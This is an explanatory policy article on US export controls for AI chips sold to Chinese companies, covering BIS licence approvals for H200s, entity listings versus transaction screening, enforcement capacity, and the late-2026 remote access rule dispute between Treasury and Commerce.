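In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published confidential licensing data on H200s and a similar AMD chip. By May, sellers had asked to supply Chinese companies with more than 3.4 million of these chips, and BIS had approved nearly 880,000, or about a quarter. BIS approved all the chips requested for Tencent, Baidu and BYD, and 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 requested for Alibaba.

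Some of the approved applications named companies that a careful reviewer might have questioned, including Beijing New Matrix and two companies with ties to Inspur, Aivres and Maginfra. Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that New York Times reporters visited the Chinese offices of Maginfra and New Matrix and found them empty. All the applications had described the risk of diversion as low. NVIDIA says all its shipments were legal and had government authorisation.

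BIS instead returned ByteDance's and Alibaba's applications for 1.12 million H200s in Southeast Asia without approving or denying them. One possible reason is that the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) relaxed BIS's policy on H200s for users in China and Macau, while these chips were going to Southeast Asia.

This limited compute as well as a refusal would have. But BIS didn't have to say whether it objected to the buyers, the location or the quantity, so other applicants learned little.

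### Which approach needs more officials?

A company can keep buying until BIS lists it, but a sale that needs a licence has to wait until BIS decides the application. The delays caused by understaffing therefore tend to make lists too weak and licensing too strict.

| Task | List of named parties | Transaction screening |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which parties are a threat | Officials, case by case | Officials write general criteria, and sellers apply them |
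| Finding new subsidiaries and fronts | Officials, helped by sellers if there is a 50 percent rule | Mostly sellers and data centres |
| Approving individual sales | Officials, for listed parties only | Officials, for every sale that meets the criteria |
| Punishing violations | Officials | Officials |

Lists depend more on official capacity, because their quality depends on the investigations behind them. BIS added 142 parties to the Entity List in fiscal year 2025, then none for about a year until the Megaspeed listings. Screening depends more on private companies, which have to gather the facts about each deal. But officials still have to decide on the applications that screening produces under the remote access rule, so a shortage of licensing staff can turn case-by-case review into a ban.

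Companies also have little reason to screen carefully unless they expect BIS to punish those that don't. Penalties for export violations rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, but a single case against Cadence, which makes chip-design software, accounted for $95 million of the roughly $108 million in administrative penalties.

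BIS also made 1,840 checks on buyers and goods across 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, an average of about 25 per country for everything it controls, including machine tools and aircraft parts. All but 54 of the checks took place after the goods had shipped. An inspector who counts chips can't see who is using them remotely, so for rented compute BIS relies heavily on data centres' customer records.

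### Does Washington want to enforce its rules?

More staff wouldn't help if officials chose not to act. On November 13, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list Megaspeed for months. "Commerce has the pen," he told CNBC, according to an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

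Three days later BIS issued the remote access rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. Politico reported that Bessent had pushed it through, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. So the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, now has to decide on licences and punish violations under a rule that the Treasury wanted more than it did.

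Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was reportedly close to Jensen Huang and had resisted tighter limits on NVIDIA's sales to China. Huang resigned that month over reports of an affair with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, whom US intelligence suspects of spying for China. China denies the spying allegations, and Trump said Jensen Huang had told him he knew nothing about them. A person familiar with BIS's Megaspeed investigation denied that NVIDIA had intervened in it.

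ChinaTalk reported that NVIDIA's board reinstated Huang under pressure from Trump about a week after the rule came out, and concluded that enforcement of the rule was "up in the air". The worry is fair, since the president had just helped the head of the company most affected by the rule. But BIS listed Megaspeed, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex and five other companies at about the same time, so it was still acting against NVIDIA's customers.

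If enforcement does weaken, outsiders may find it hard to notice, because licence decisions are normally confidential. BIS could approve large rentals, or accept doubtful claims that chips only run recommender systems, without the public finding out. The H200 approvals became known only because a congressional committee released them. Additions to the Entity List, by contrast, are published, so anyone can see when they stop. Lutnick has reportedly agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 10 (Financial Express, *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*). A more direct test of enforcement comes after February 17, 2027, when BIS will have to decide what to do about data centres that still serve Chinese companies without a licence.
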